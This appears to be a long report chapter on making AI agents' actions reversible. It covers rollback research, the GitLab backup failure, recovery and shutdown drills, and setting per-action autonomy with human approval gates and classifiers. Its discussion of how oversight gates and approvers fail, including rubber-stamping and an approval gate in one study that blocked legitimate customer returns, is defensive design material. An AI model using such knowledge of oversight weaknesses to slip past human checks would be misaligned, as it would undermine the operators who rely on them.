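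They compared their system with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four scheduling problems from their own benchmark. In one, friends are collecting each other from an airport before a wedding when an accident triples the travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived at 12:40. In another, after a flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 planned a Thanksgiving dinner with nobody at home to watch the oven, although the instructions forbade leaving it unattended.

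These failures are a good reason to keep the record of completed actions outside the model. They are weaker evidence for Chang and Geng's system, since no success rates are reported. Chang and Geng say only their system handled the accident correctly, but they also describe o1's plan as feasible. The test used schedules rather than real bookings, so it didn't show whether cancellations would have worked.

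Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Two of the agents can only read, one to detect faults and one to diagnose them. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. Each repair follows a fixed procedure:

1. The software records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands while no other agent can change anything.
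3. The software compares the severity of the fault before and after, measured by a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise the change stays.

In one example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad version and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent reverses the installation and severity returns to 15. The system either refuses an action it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For instance, when the agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

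Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after a repair than it was when the system found the fault. The proof assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is difficult in practice, particularly when the action affects something outside the system. They call the severity during a repair "hidden" because other agents don't see it, but customers would see it, and someone who tries to order while severity is 30 may not be able to. The severity measure also leaves out disclosure, so a repair that clears every alert by opening a private database to the public would count as a success.

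STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two collections of cloud faults, whether it used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the agent's ability to try a repair, undo it and try another. Reversibility can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, at least where software can measure whether an attempt helped.

### How far back to go

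When something goes wrong halfway through a task, undoing everything wastes good work, and undoing too little leaves the mistake in place. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants, counting only compensable and irreversible actions as conflicts. Where possible, the software reverses or compensates for every action after that point, and the agent then replans the rest of the task.

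They tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven methods. In each run, the agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report. Right after the agent first took an action it couldn't exactly undo, the user changed the instructions in a way that contradicted that action. For instance, after the agent sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead.

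| Method | Quality (out of 5) | Steps wasted | Actions reversed or compensated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality could easily be due to chance. The last column matters more for a public-facing system, because a customer or supplier may notice each cancellation.

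The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on when the user objects. In that test the user objected immediately, so the agent rarely had more than one action to undo. In a further test with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues also delayed the objection until the agent had taken all its hard-to-undo actions. The rule then wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, a ratio of less than four. People often discover an agent's errors late, so the smaller ratio is probably the better guide.

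The rule also needs a capable model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07 for quality, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the user's change. It doesn't save computation either. With DeepSeek-V3, it processed about 17 per cent more text than restarting did.

Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to their chosen point takes the least work, but only compared with other methods that undo everything after the point they choose. Suppose the travel site's agent books the hotel, a flight from the wrong airport, and then the train. The rule keeps the hotel but requires undoing the train booking as well as the flight, even though the train ticket may still be good. The STRATUS team is exploring whether a model could choose which actions to undo. This would avoid the waste but give the model another chance to make a mistake.

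An agent that returns to an earlier state may simply repeat its error. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* by restoring the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, while keeping notes on what went wrong. The notes record what the agent learned but omit its situation before the restoration, which is now out of date. On three benchmarks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

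### What restoring the system leaves behind

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has done outside the restored system, and can make the agent repeat it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a supplier, and an employee then restores the agent to a state from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends a new request. If the wording differs slightly from the first request, the payment provider has no reason to treat it as a duplicate. The retailer needs a list of completed payments that stays unchanged when the agent is restored, and the payment tool has to check that list before each payment.

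Undoing a task that spans several systems is harder still. An agent might edit a file, add a database record and call another company's service, and each system may keep old versions in its own way or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with its changes. To cancel the task, the software would restore a saved version where one exists and compensate for the change where none does. According to the paper, researchers have not yet studied coordinated rollback across such a mix of systems. If two agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes must leave the other's intact. STRATUS avoids that problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time, so the others have to wait.

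Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and stored state and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's stored facts, others compensate for a half-finished task, and fewer undo an effect on the outside world. The survey isn't exhaustive, and interest in rollback is growing, since none of the works from before 2025 offered it and 9.5 per cent of those from 2026 did. Still, an organisation that buys an agent should assume it has no rollback until the supplier demonstrates it.

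Copies that make errors reversible can also conflict with people's right to have their data erased. The GDPR gives people this right, with exceptions, and requires the organisation to act without undue delay. If a customer of the retailer asks for erasure, her data may remain in the marked record, the versions saved before each edit, and the backups. Ding and colleagues add that an agent's own summaries and search indexes can retain facts after someone deletes the original. Some designs keep a permanent, unalterable record, which is excellent for tracing errors but doesn't allow erasure.

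The retailer can reduce the conflict by handling the two kinds of deletion differently. When the agent deletes accounts on its own initiative, the 30-day window should apply. When a customer asks for erasure, an employee can confirm her identity and the request, and the software can then erase the record without the wait. Backups that nobody can edit should expire on a fixed schedule. Until they do, the retailer needs a list of erased customer numbers, so that anyone who restores a backup can erase those customers' records again before the service reopens.

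## Testing recovery before deployment

Suppose the retailer adds a waiting period for deletions, saves old prices and keeps its backups in a separate account. It still doesn't know whether its employees could use any of these to correct a mistake on a Sunday. To find out before customers depend on the agent, the employees have to make the mistake deliberately in a copy of the system and recover from it.

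### How GitLab's backups failed

GitLab runs a website where developers store code and manage projects. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair the standby copy of the site's database accidentally deleted the main database. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB. AI played no part. GitLab had four ways of copying its data.

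| Method | What staff found when they needed it |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's storage service | The storage was empty. The export program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them. |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks | GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers, because it assumed the other methods were enough. |
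| Standby copy of the database | Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair it. |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | It worked, but the latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old. |

GitLab lost only about six hours of changes because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot that day to try out a new database setup. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment ran on cheap, slow disks, and the site was down for about as long. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other software of changes. GitLab removes them from test copies to avoid accidentally sending real notifications, so staff had to recover them separately. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts, but the code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

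GitLab's backup methods did not fail independently, so counting them before the accident would have overstated how safe the data was. If four methods each work nine times in ten and fail independently, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. But GitLab left the disk snapshots off because it trusted the other methods, and the repair that led to the accident had already emptied the standby copy.

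Trying to restore the daily export would have revealed within minutes that the storage was empty. GitLab did not test the export regularly because nobody was responsible for testing it. Afterwards it began taking snapshots every hour, planned automatic restoration tests and decided to put someone in charge of keeping data safe.

### Six steps of a recovery drill

A drill should follow the same order for every action that changes something:

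1. Choose the worst credible error the agent could make with that action.
2. Cause the error in a copy of the system, without warning the people who would have to notice it.
3. Time how long they take to notice it, stop the agent and restore what it changed.
4. Check what is missing, including work that people did after the error.
5. Record everyone whose knowledge, password or permission the recovery needed.
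6. Repeat the drill after any change that could affect the result.

The worst credible error is the largest one that the agent's permissions allow and that it could plausibly make. For the wholesaler's agent, this is 400 wrong deletions in a night. The test should cover all 400 accounts, because restoring one proves little about restoring 400. The GitLab accident suggests a harder test, in which the newest backup is missing. An employee can simulate the error by running the same commands from the agent's account, which also confirms what that account can do.

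The test copy must be completely separate from the live system, unlike the test environment from which PocketOS's agent deleted live data. It needs its own passwords and tokens that don't work on the live system, and its email and payment functions should reach only test accounts. It also needs as much data as the live system, because restoring the full database may take hours even if a small one takes seconds. IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors the live one as closely as possible, but warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world.

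A drill that starts with a request to restore account 4471 doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed its deletion. In the wholesaler's formula, r is the chance that someone both notices an error and undoes it. If employees notice 80 per cent of wrong deletions and can restore 95 per cent of those, r is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. That is below 0.84, so the wholesaler should pay for approval even though its backups nearly always work.

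The wholesaler can also work out how many drills it needs. If r were only 0.84, employees would still correct 18 planted errors in a row about 4 per cent of the time. Eighteen successes without a failure are therefore fairly good evidence that r is higher, and at £5 per restoration they cost £90. The wholesaler would need about 300 successes in a row to show equally well that r is at least 0.99. This calculation assumes that each restoration succeeds or fails independently, which isn't quite true of 18 restorations from one backup in one week. If next month's backup is faulty, every restoration from it could fail.

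If one administrator did most of the recovery work, the team should repeat the drill without her. It should also contact any supplier it would depend on for recovery, as PocketOS depended on Railway, and time the reply.

IMDA lists changes that should trigger a review of an agent, such as a new model, a modified tool, a different business context or unusual behaviour. It suggests a light review for a small change to the prompt and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. A recovery drill also needs repeating when, for example, the database software changes, the data grows or an administrator leaves. An upgrade could easily introduce a version mismatch like the one that stopped GitLab's export.

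### Restoring the original can destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi used text files to test whether software can undo an agent's edit without losing later work. An agent edited a file, a second writer made a later change, and the researchers' software then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways.

| Method of undoing | Later change in a separate paragraph | Later change on the same line |
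|---|---|---|
| Put the whole old file back | Erased the later change | Erased the later change |
| Put the old file back only if nobody has changed it since | Undid nothing and kept the later change | Undid nothing and kept the later change |
| Three-way merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later change | Undid nothing and kept the later change |

A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file after it and the current file, and undoes only the agent's changes. Each method gave the same result on all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. When the software could not save a copy beforehand, it did not apply the agent's edit.

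A database test showed that a recovery drill can miss data loss if it checks only whether the database matches its original state. The agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the original state but also erased the new row.

An undo command can also work in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones. Git, which developers use to track versions of their files, stores each set of changes as a commit. Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels committing as restorable because a command called a soft reset undoes it. The reset worked for ordinary commits. But when the agent committed during a merge, which combines two versions of a project, the reset brought the files back and lost Git's record of the merge. In another test, where a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the current version instead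 of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk.

In the experiment with closed browser tabs, reopening a tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Restarting the whole browser did not restore the text in Chromium or Firefox. The versions and testing methods also differed, so the choice of browser may not account for the whole difference.

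All these tests were small and tightly controlled, with two or four made-up examples per scenario and changes made one at a time. The researchers chose cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in practice. They do suggest that the retailer's drill would be more useful if an employee made some ordinary changes between the error and the restoration, and the team then checked that those changes survived.

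### When a drill changes the decision

The hypothetical online shop expects to need six hours to restore its order database. In a drill, its staff notice the deletion and decide what to do within an hour, as expected, but the restoration takes 11 hours.

| Step | Estimated hours | Measured hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find someone who can open the backup account | 0 | 2 |
| Copy the database back | 6 | 6 |
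| Rebuild the product search | 0 | 2 |
| Check orders against payments | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

The estimate for copying was correct, but the shop had forgotten everything else. The lost sales are now

£20,000 × (1 + 11) × 0.4 = £96,000

instead of £56,000. Since half the price of each order goes on goods and delivery, the lost profit rises from £28,000 to £48,000.

Measuring the recovery time can change how much the agent should do alone. Suppose one in 200 clean-ups of old records would delete the database, and an engineer's review costs £100 per clean-up and catches 60 per cent of such errors. With the estimated recovery time, the review saves an average of 0.6 × 0.005 × £28,000 = £84 per clean-up, less than it costs. With the measured time, it saves £144. The shop should therefore require the review, which it would have wrongly rejected without the drill.

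The shop could also shorten the recovery by giving a second employee access to the backup account, which might save two hours, worth £16,000 in lost sales, per outage. It should keep using 11 hours as its recovery time until another drill confirms the improvement. If several drills give different times, the slowest is a safer choice than the average, because employees who know they are in a drill are probably faster than tired colleagues at three in the morning.

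### What official guidance asks for

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to test their recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions.

In the United States, Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, provide guidance from the standards institute NIST for federal agencies. A standard from the Missouri Office of Administration specifies what a test of a contingency plan should cover:

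- restoring the system from backups on different equipment;
- coordination between recovery teams;
- internal and external connections;
- performance on the replacement equipment;
- the return to normal operations;
- notification procedures.

Under the Missouri standard, the test scenario should be as realistic as possible and should be either the worst case or the most likely one. The test can be a classroom or "tabletop" exercise, in which staff discuss what they would do. Such a discussion can reveal that two people each expect the other to call the regulator. It would not have helped GitLab much, because the engineers would probably have agreed to restore the latest export without discovering that it didn't exist.

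IMDA's advice on testing mostly concerns the agent's own behaviour. IMDA recommends checking before deployment whether the agent follows its procedures, requests approval when required and copes with errors. It also recommends repeating these tests many times, because an agent may respond differently to the same input.

IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave two coding agents only to its own employees. The employees could not connect the agents to outside tools through MCP and could use them only on non-critical systems that held less data. During this phase, GovTech prepared central logging and monitoring for the wider release. A public-facing service could use a similar first phase to measure how long real recoveries take while few customers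 depend on the agent.

### How many organisations test recovery

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell recovery products. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) summarises a survey of 804 senior managers at large organisations that already used agents. Rubrik, which sells software that undoes agents' mistakes, supported the research. Only 30 per cent of respondents had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, and 43 per cent said their recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Targets for recovery time were in place for 95 per cent, but nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined.

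The backup company Keepit surveyed more than 300 IT decision-makers. According to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), 94 per cent were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but 52 per cent had doubts. These figures are hard to reconcile, which suggests that answers about confidence depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

In Keepit's survey, only 32 per cent of respondents tested their recovery plans monthly, but Keepit's *The illusion of control* puts the share who rarely or never test at just 1 per cent. A company that tests once a year could meet DORA's minimum. A more worrying finding is that for every four companies that ran a yearly test on software such as email and documents, only one tested the systems that control logins. Employees who can't log in may be unable to reach their backups.

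Rolling back an agent without interrupting the service is harder still. Deccan Herald's *AI agents require more manual oversight than they deliver* reports that 81 per cent of Indian respondents to another survey couldn't do this.

The British government's figures are more independent, but they cover plans instead of tests. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that only 25 per cent of UK businesses had a formal incident response plan. The figure comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned with the Home Office. It isn't comparable with Economist Enterprise's results, which cover only organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

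All these surveys rely on what respondents report about their own organisations. In January 2017, GitLab might well have reported a daily database backup, unaware that those backups were failing. An organisation that depends on a supplier to recover its data should therefore ask when the supplier last restored a customer's data, how long it took and what was missing.

### What a drill cannot reproduce

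A drill can test how quickly the organisation limits the harm from an error, though it cannot show how to undo the disclosure of a customer's address to strangers or how many customers would leave after a wrong answer.

To test recovery from a disclosure, the retailer can have its agent send a made-up customer's record to the wrong test account. The team must then use the logs to find out who received it, prepare the notice to the data protection authority and write to the made-up customer. The exercise should show whether the team could submit an accurate notice within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. The retailer should also send a test warning to its public contact address on a Saturday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal arrived by email, and agency staff didn't see it until the next day.

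The broadband provider can rehearse a correction in the same way. It can measure how long it takes to find the 3,000 customers who received the wrong answer and write them an accurate message. It can't learn from the rehearsal how those customers would react.

Shutdown is particularly worth practising. INFORMS's *Cyber Resilience in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) recommends regular drills that simulate a misbehaving agent and measure how long it takes to stop. Few organisations seem ready for this. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 professionals for its *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026). Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. In a security incident, 56 per cent didn't know how long a shutdown would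 take, and 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour.

An hour may be too slow, since software that sends 200 emails a second finishes the retailer's 400,000 in about 33 minutes. The drill should also measure the time until the agent's last action, not until an employee presses the off switch, because queued emails may still go out and scheduled jobs or other agents may continue the work.

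Once the agent has stopped, employees should do its work by hand for a few hours. IMDA warns that employees may no longer know how to perform critical processes if agents have taken over the tasks that new staff used to learn from. If they can't handle refunds without the agent, the retailer will be under pressure to restart it before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Pass and fail criteria

A team should agree on the criteria before the drill, because afterwards it will be tempted to call whatever happened acceptable. The time limits should come from the estimated cost of delay and from the undo window. For a drill in which the retailer's agent wrongly deletes 400 accounts, the criteria might be:

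| What the team checks | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Employees notice within 24 hours without a hint | They notice later or need a hint |
| Shutdown | The agent's last deletion comes within five minutes of the decision to stop it | Deletions continue after that, even from a queue |
| Restoration | All 400 accounts work again within eight hours | Any account is missing or takes longer |
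| Later work | Every order that other customers placed in the meantime survives | The restoration erases or changes any of them |
| People | Employees on an ordinary weekend shift manage with the permissions they have | They need an absent colleague or a new permission |
| Notification | The team lists every affected customer correctly within four hours | The list is late, incomplete or wrong |

The action should pass only if it meets every criterion, because a fast restoration doesn't make up for erasing other customers' orders. If it fails, the retailer should treat deletion as irreversible until the team has fixed the cause and passed a new drill. A pass should expire after a year, or sooner if the retailer changes the database, the backups or the weekend staff.

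## Setting the level of autonomy, action by action

After sorting its agent's actions and running its drills, the retailer knows the class of each action, how many people an error would reach, how much it would harm them and how well employees recovered in practice. It can now choose one of three levels of autonomy for each action:

- alone: the agent acts at once, and an employee later checks a sample of its log;
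- within limits: the agent acts at once, but beyond a set amount, number or kind of recipient the software makes it ask an employee;
- with approval: the agent prepares the action, which waits at an approval gate until an employee allows it.

If even approval seems too risky, the retailer can remove the function.

The choice takes four steps:

1. Start from the class, but treat the action as irreversible if it failed its drill.
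2. Estimate the average cost of an error by multiplying reach by severity and allowing for the errors that employees noticed and undid in the drill.
3. Require approval if it would save more than it costs.
4. Otherwise, work out what a whole day of repeated errors would cost. If the retailer can afford that, the agent can act alone. If not, set limits that make it affordable.

This calculation doesn't work for harm that has no reasonable price, such as the harm from giving a stranger someone's address. The retailer should change the software so that the agent can't easily cause such harm, and require approval where that isn't possible.

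### Levels for the retailer's eight actions

Suppose the retailer's agent errs as often as the wholesaler's, once in 200 actions, and an approver again catches 60 per cent of the errors. Each approval costs £1 for two minutes' work and saves, on average, 0.3 per cent of the average cost of an error. For mass emails, the table uses the earlier assumption that one mailing in 100 contains a mistake.

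| Action | Class | Average cost of an error | Approval saves | Level and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | None until the agent passes the details on | Nothing | Alone. The software opens only the records of the customer in the chat. |
| Change a delivery address before dispatch | R1 | £8. A lost parcel costs £60, but in the drill nine errors in ten cost only £2 to correct. | 2p | Alone. Customers request about 120 changes a day, so even a day of nothing but errors would cost under £1,000. |
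| Refund £50 | R2 | £50 at most | 15p | Within limits of £100 per refund and £1,000 a day. |
| Refund £2,000 | R3 | £1,100. Employees recover half the money on average, using £100 of their time. | £3.30 | With approval. |
| Email one customer | R4 | £5 | 1.5p | Within limits. The email can go only to the address on the account, and the agent can send 100 an hour. |
| Email 400,000 customers | R4 | £12,000, with a 24-hour hold after the first 4,000 | £72 | With approval. An employee spends half an hour on it, which costs £15. |
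| Delete an account | R3, but R4 for now because the drill failed | £100 | 30p, or £120 for a batch of 400 | With approval of each batch. |
| Post a public status notice | R4 | £20,000 | £60 | With approval, except for notices that an employee wrote in advance. |

Without the hold, having a second reviewer approve the mass email would save £1,200 per mailing. The hold already prevents most of that loss, so a second reviewer would be hard to justify on savings alone. But the savings don't account for disclosure to the first 4,000 recipients, which the hold can't undo. The approver should therefore open a test copy as a customer would receive it, a check that the employee at Bee Cheng Hiang skipped.

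Suppose the drill failed because the weekend staff had to call an absent administrator to restore the accounts. That failure is the main reason deletion needs approval. Checking all 400 accounts in a batch would cost £400 and save only £120. Checking a random sample of 20 costs £20 and works well if the agent's errors come in clusters. If the agent misreads its rule in one batch out of 20, and a tenth of that batch is wrong, a sample from that batch has an 88 per cent chance of including a wrong account. Checking the sample then saves about £176 per batch. The sample is much worse at finding isolated errors. If two accounts in 400 were wrong, it would miss both about nine times in ten.

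Now suppose the team gives the weekend staff the missing permission and passes a new drill, in which employees notice and restore 95 per cent of the accounts at £5 each. The average cost of an error then falls from £100 to about £10, and checking the sample saves only £17. Although the model and its error rate are the same, the agent can now delete up to 50 accounts a day.

The status notice shows why a level may need an exception. If the website fails at three in the morning, waiting until nine for approval leaves customers without an explanation for six hours. An employee can write a few notices in advance, such as "We know about a problem with the checkout and are working on it", and the agent can post one when the monitoring software confirms the fault, but any other wording has to wait for approval.

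### Why chat replies can go out while the mass email waits

The retailer's agent also sends about 2,000 chat replies a day, which are irreversible in the same sense as the mass email. Approving all of them would cost £2,000 a day. If the average error costs a customer £5, approval would save £30 a day.

The retailer should therefore let the agent reply within limits that don't depend on it following instructions. The software gives the agent only the records of the customer who has logged in, so it can't look up a stranger's address. Opening hours, fees and deadlines come from a list that an employee has checked. If a reply contains a price or discount that isn't on the list, the software holds the reply for an employee to check.

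An employee also reads 50 randomly chosen replies each day. If a tenth of customers ask about closing times and the agent gives them all the same wrong answer, the sample will almost certainly include one of those replies. The employee can correct the list after about 200 wrong replies instead of the 1,400 that would go out in a week without checks. A rarer error takes longer to find. If it affects one reply in 1,000, each day's sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including it.

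Even with these limits, the software could still disclose data by matching a chat to the wrong customer. The retailer can test for this by regularly opening chats from made-up accounts and checking whose data appears.

### What governments advise and what the law requires

Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its agentic AI framework on 20 May 2026. The digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as guidance in its launch notice for the original version, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, so it doesn't bind companies. The framework names reversibility both as a factor in the risk of an action and as a reason for human approval.

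IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything the user wants to approve personally. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, these examples would require human approval for every chat reply and £50 refund. IMDA presumably doesn't intend that, since it calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

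The framework includes a case study that resembles the retailer's table. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of request to its own IT helpdesk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent resolves 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

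Dayos also lets the agent handle access requests without an engineer because it considers them fully reversible. That seems too generous, because the person may read the files before an administrator withdraws access. IMDA's account gives an annual saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the levels work.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customers' home addresses arguably goes beyond that.

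The guidance, which is advisory, lists reversibility as one of several human controls, alongside live monitoring, interruption and mandatory approval. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its closing advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". The law firm A&O Shearman summarises the guidance as calling for human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, so an action can need oversight for either reason. A later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), also advisory, recommends approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" but doesn't mention reversibility in that recommendation.

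Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. A retailer's AI support agent would usually fall outside it. The duties start on different dates for different kinds of high-risk system, so an organisation should check which date applies to its own.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't sort actions by reversibility or require approval for every irreversible one. But an organisation could struggle to show that a person can "reverse" a letter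 that has already told a family their benefits have stopped.

### How many requests employees would face

If the retailer followed the classes alone, an employee would have to approve every R2, R3 or R4 action. On an average day, that would mean 2,000 chat replies, 400 single emails, 15 small refunds, three large ones, 13 deletions, and perhaps one notice or mailing. At two minutes each, these 2,432 requests would take 81 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees. With the levels in the table, employees would get about four requests a day, plus any replies that the software holds.

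In Anthropic's sample of real use, which is the best available evidence, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible. A rule that stopped an agent only before those calls would therefore stop it about once in 125 calls. The retailer's agent would stop far more often, because single emails alone make up 11 per cent of its tool calls, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

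Anthropic also found that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. That figure is probably too high, because Claude, which rated the calls, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without approving the action, and in a support chat that person may be the customer. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, so it couldn't tell whether the action was real or part of a test, or whether an employee reviewed the result later.

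Anthropic found that people were involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. It suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### What approvers catch

By default, users of Claude Code have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic, new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users.

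Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is plausible for code that a developer can test and revert, but less so for a public-facing system, where nobody can stop an email that has already gone out. Experienced users' higher interruption rate also doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

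The rise in automatic approval should concern the retailer, because an employee tired of clicking could remove a safeguard that protects every customer. Only the person responsible for the service should be able to change an action's level of autonomy, and the approval screen shouldn't have an "always allow" button.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. This doesn't prove that people are approving requests without checking them, since most requests may deserve approval. If an agent errs once in 200 actions, a perfect approver would refuse five requests in 1,000. An approver who catches 60 per cent of the errors would refuse three, and one who reads nothing would refuse none, so all three would approve more than 99 per cent.

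The same calculation limits what the retailer can learn from IMDA's suggested checks. IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or a very fast response may reveal inattention. A two-second response to a 300-word email is good evidence of inattention, but the rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the retailer also knows how often the agent errs.

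The 60 per cent catch rate in these examples is an assumption, and the retailer should replace it with its own figure. It can measure this by mixing made-up errors with ordinary requests, without telling the approvers which are which, and counting how many of the errors they refuse. If they catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. The made-up errors should resemble the agent's real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. The software also has to block any made-up error that an approver lets through.

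How the request is written probably also affects the result. IMDA advises keeping requests short but clear about the risk, and asking for a written reason before high-risk decisions. For the mass email, the approver needs to see the number of recipients, the offer and deadline, and the message as it will appear, but the agent's assurance that it has checked everything adds little.

### What automatic gates cost

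Software can block some actions without asking a person about each one. Anthropic describes a classifier, a model that judges an agent's proposed actions. If a user vaguely asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches from a shared server, the classifier would block the deletion. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Cursor says that its own classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. After a block, the agent can often find a safer way to continue. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many harmful actions the classifier missed.

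A classifier may also miss the same errors as the agent, as Ghanem's formula for overlapping errors shows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve the action when the stakes are high. The retailer should therefore test an automatic checker on the agent's real errors before letting it replace an employee.

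*POLAR* tests a gate based directly on reversibility. A person first describes which actions undo each tool's effects. When the agent proposes a change, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score:

- an exact reversal scores up to 1, depending on how confident the person is in the description;
- a compensation scores the confidence multiplied by the share that survives, so with 90 per cent confidence and a 10 per cent loss it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81;
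- an irreversible step scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. An action with steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.81 passes. If any step scores 0, the gate blocks the action whatever the other steps score. Using the lowest score means that several easily reversed steps can't offset one that is impossible to reverse. But it doesn't account for losses that add up, so a trip with five cancellation fees can score the same as a trip with one.

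The researchers tried the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With the gate, the average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. Across all three companies, those two models did worse with the gate in five of their six combinations.

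For the retailer, the reward fell in five of the six models, and for gpt-oss-120B it dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are legitimate requests and a common reason people contact a shop.

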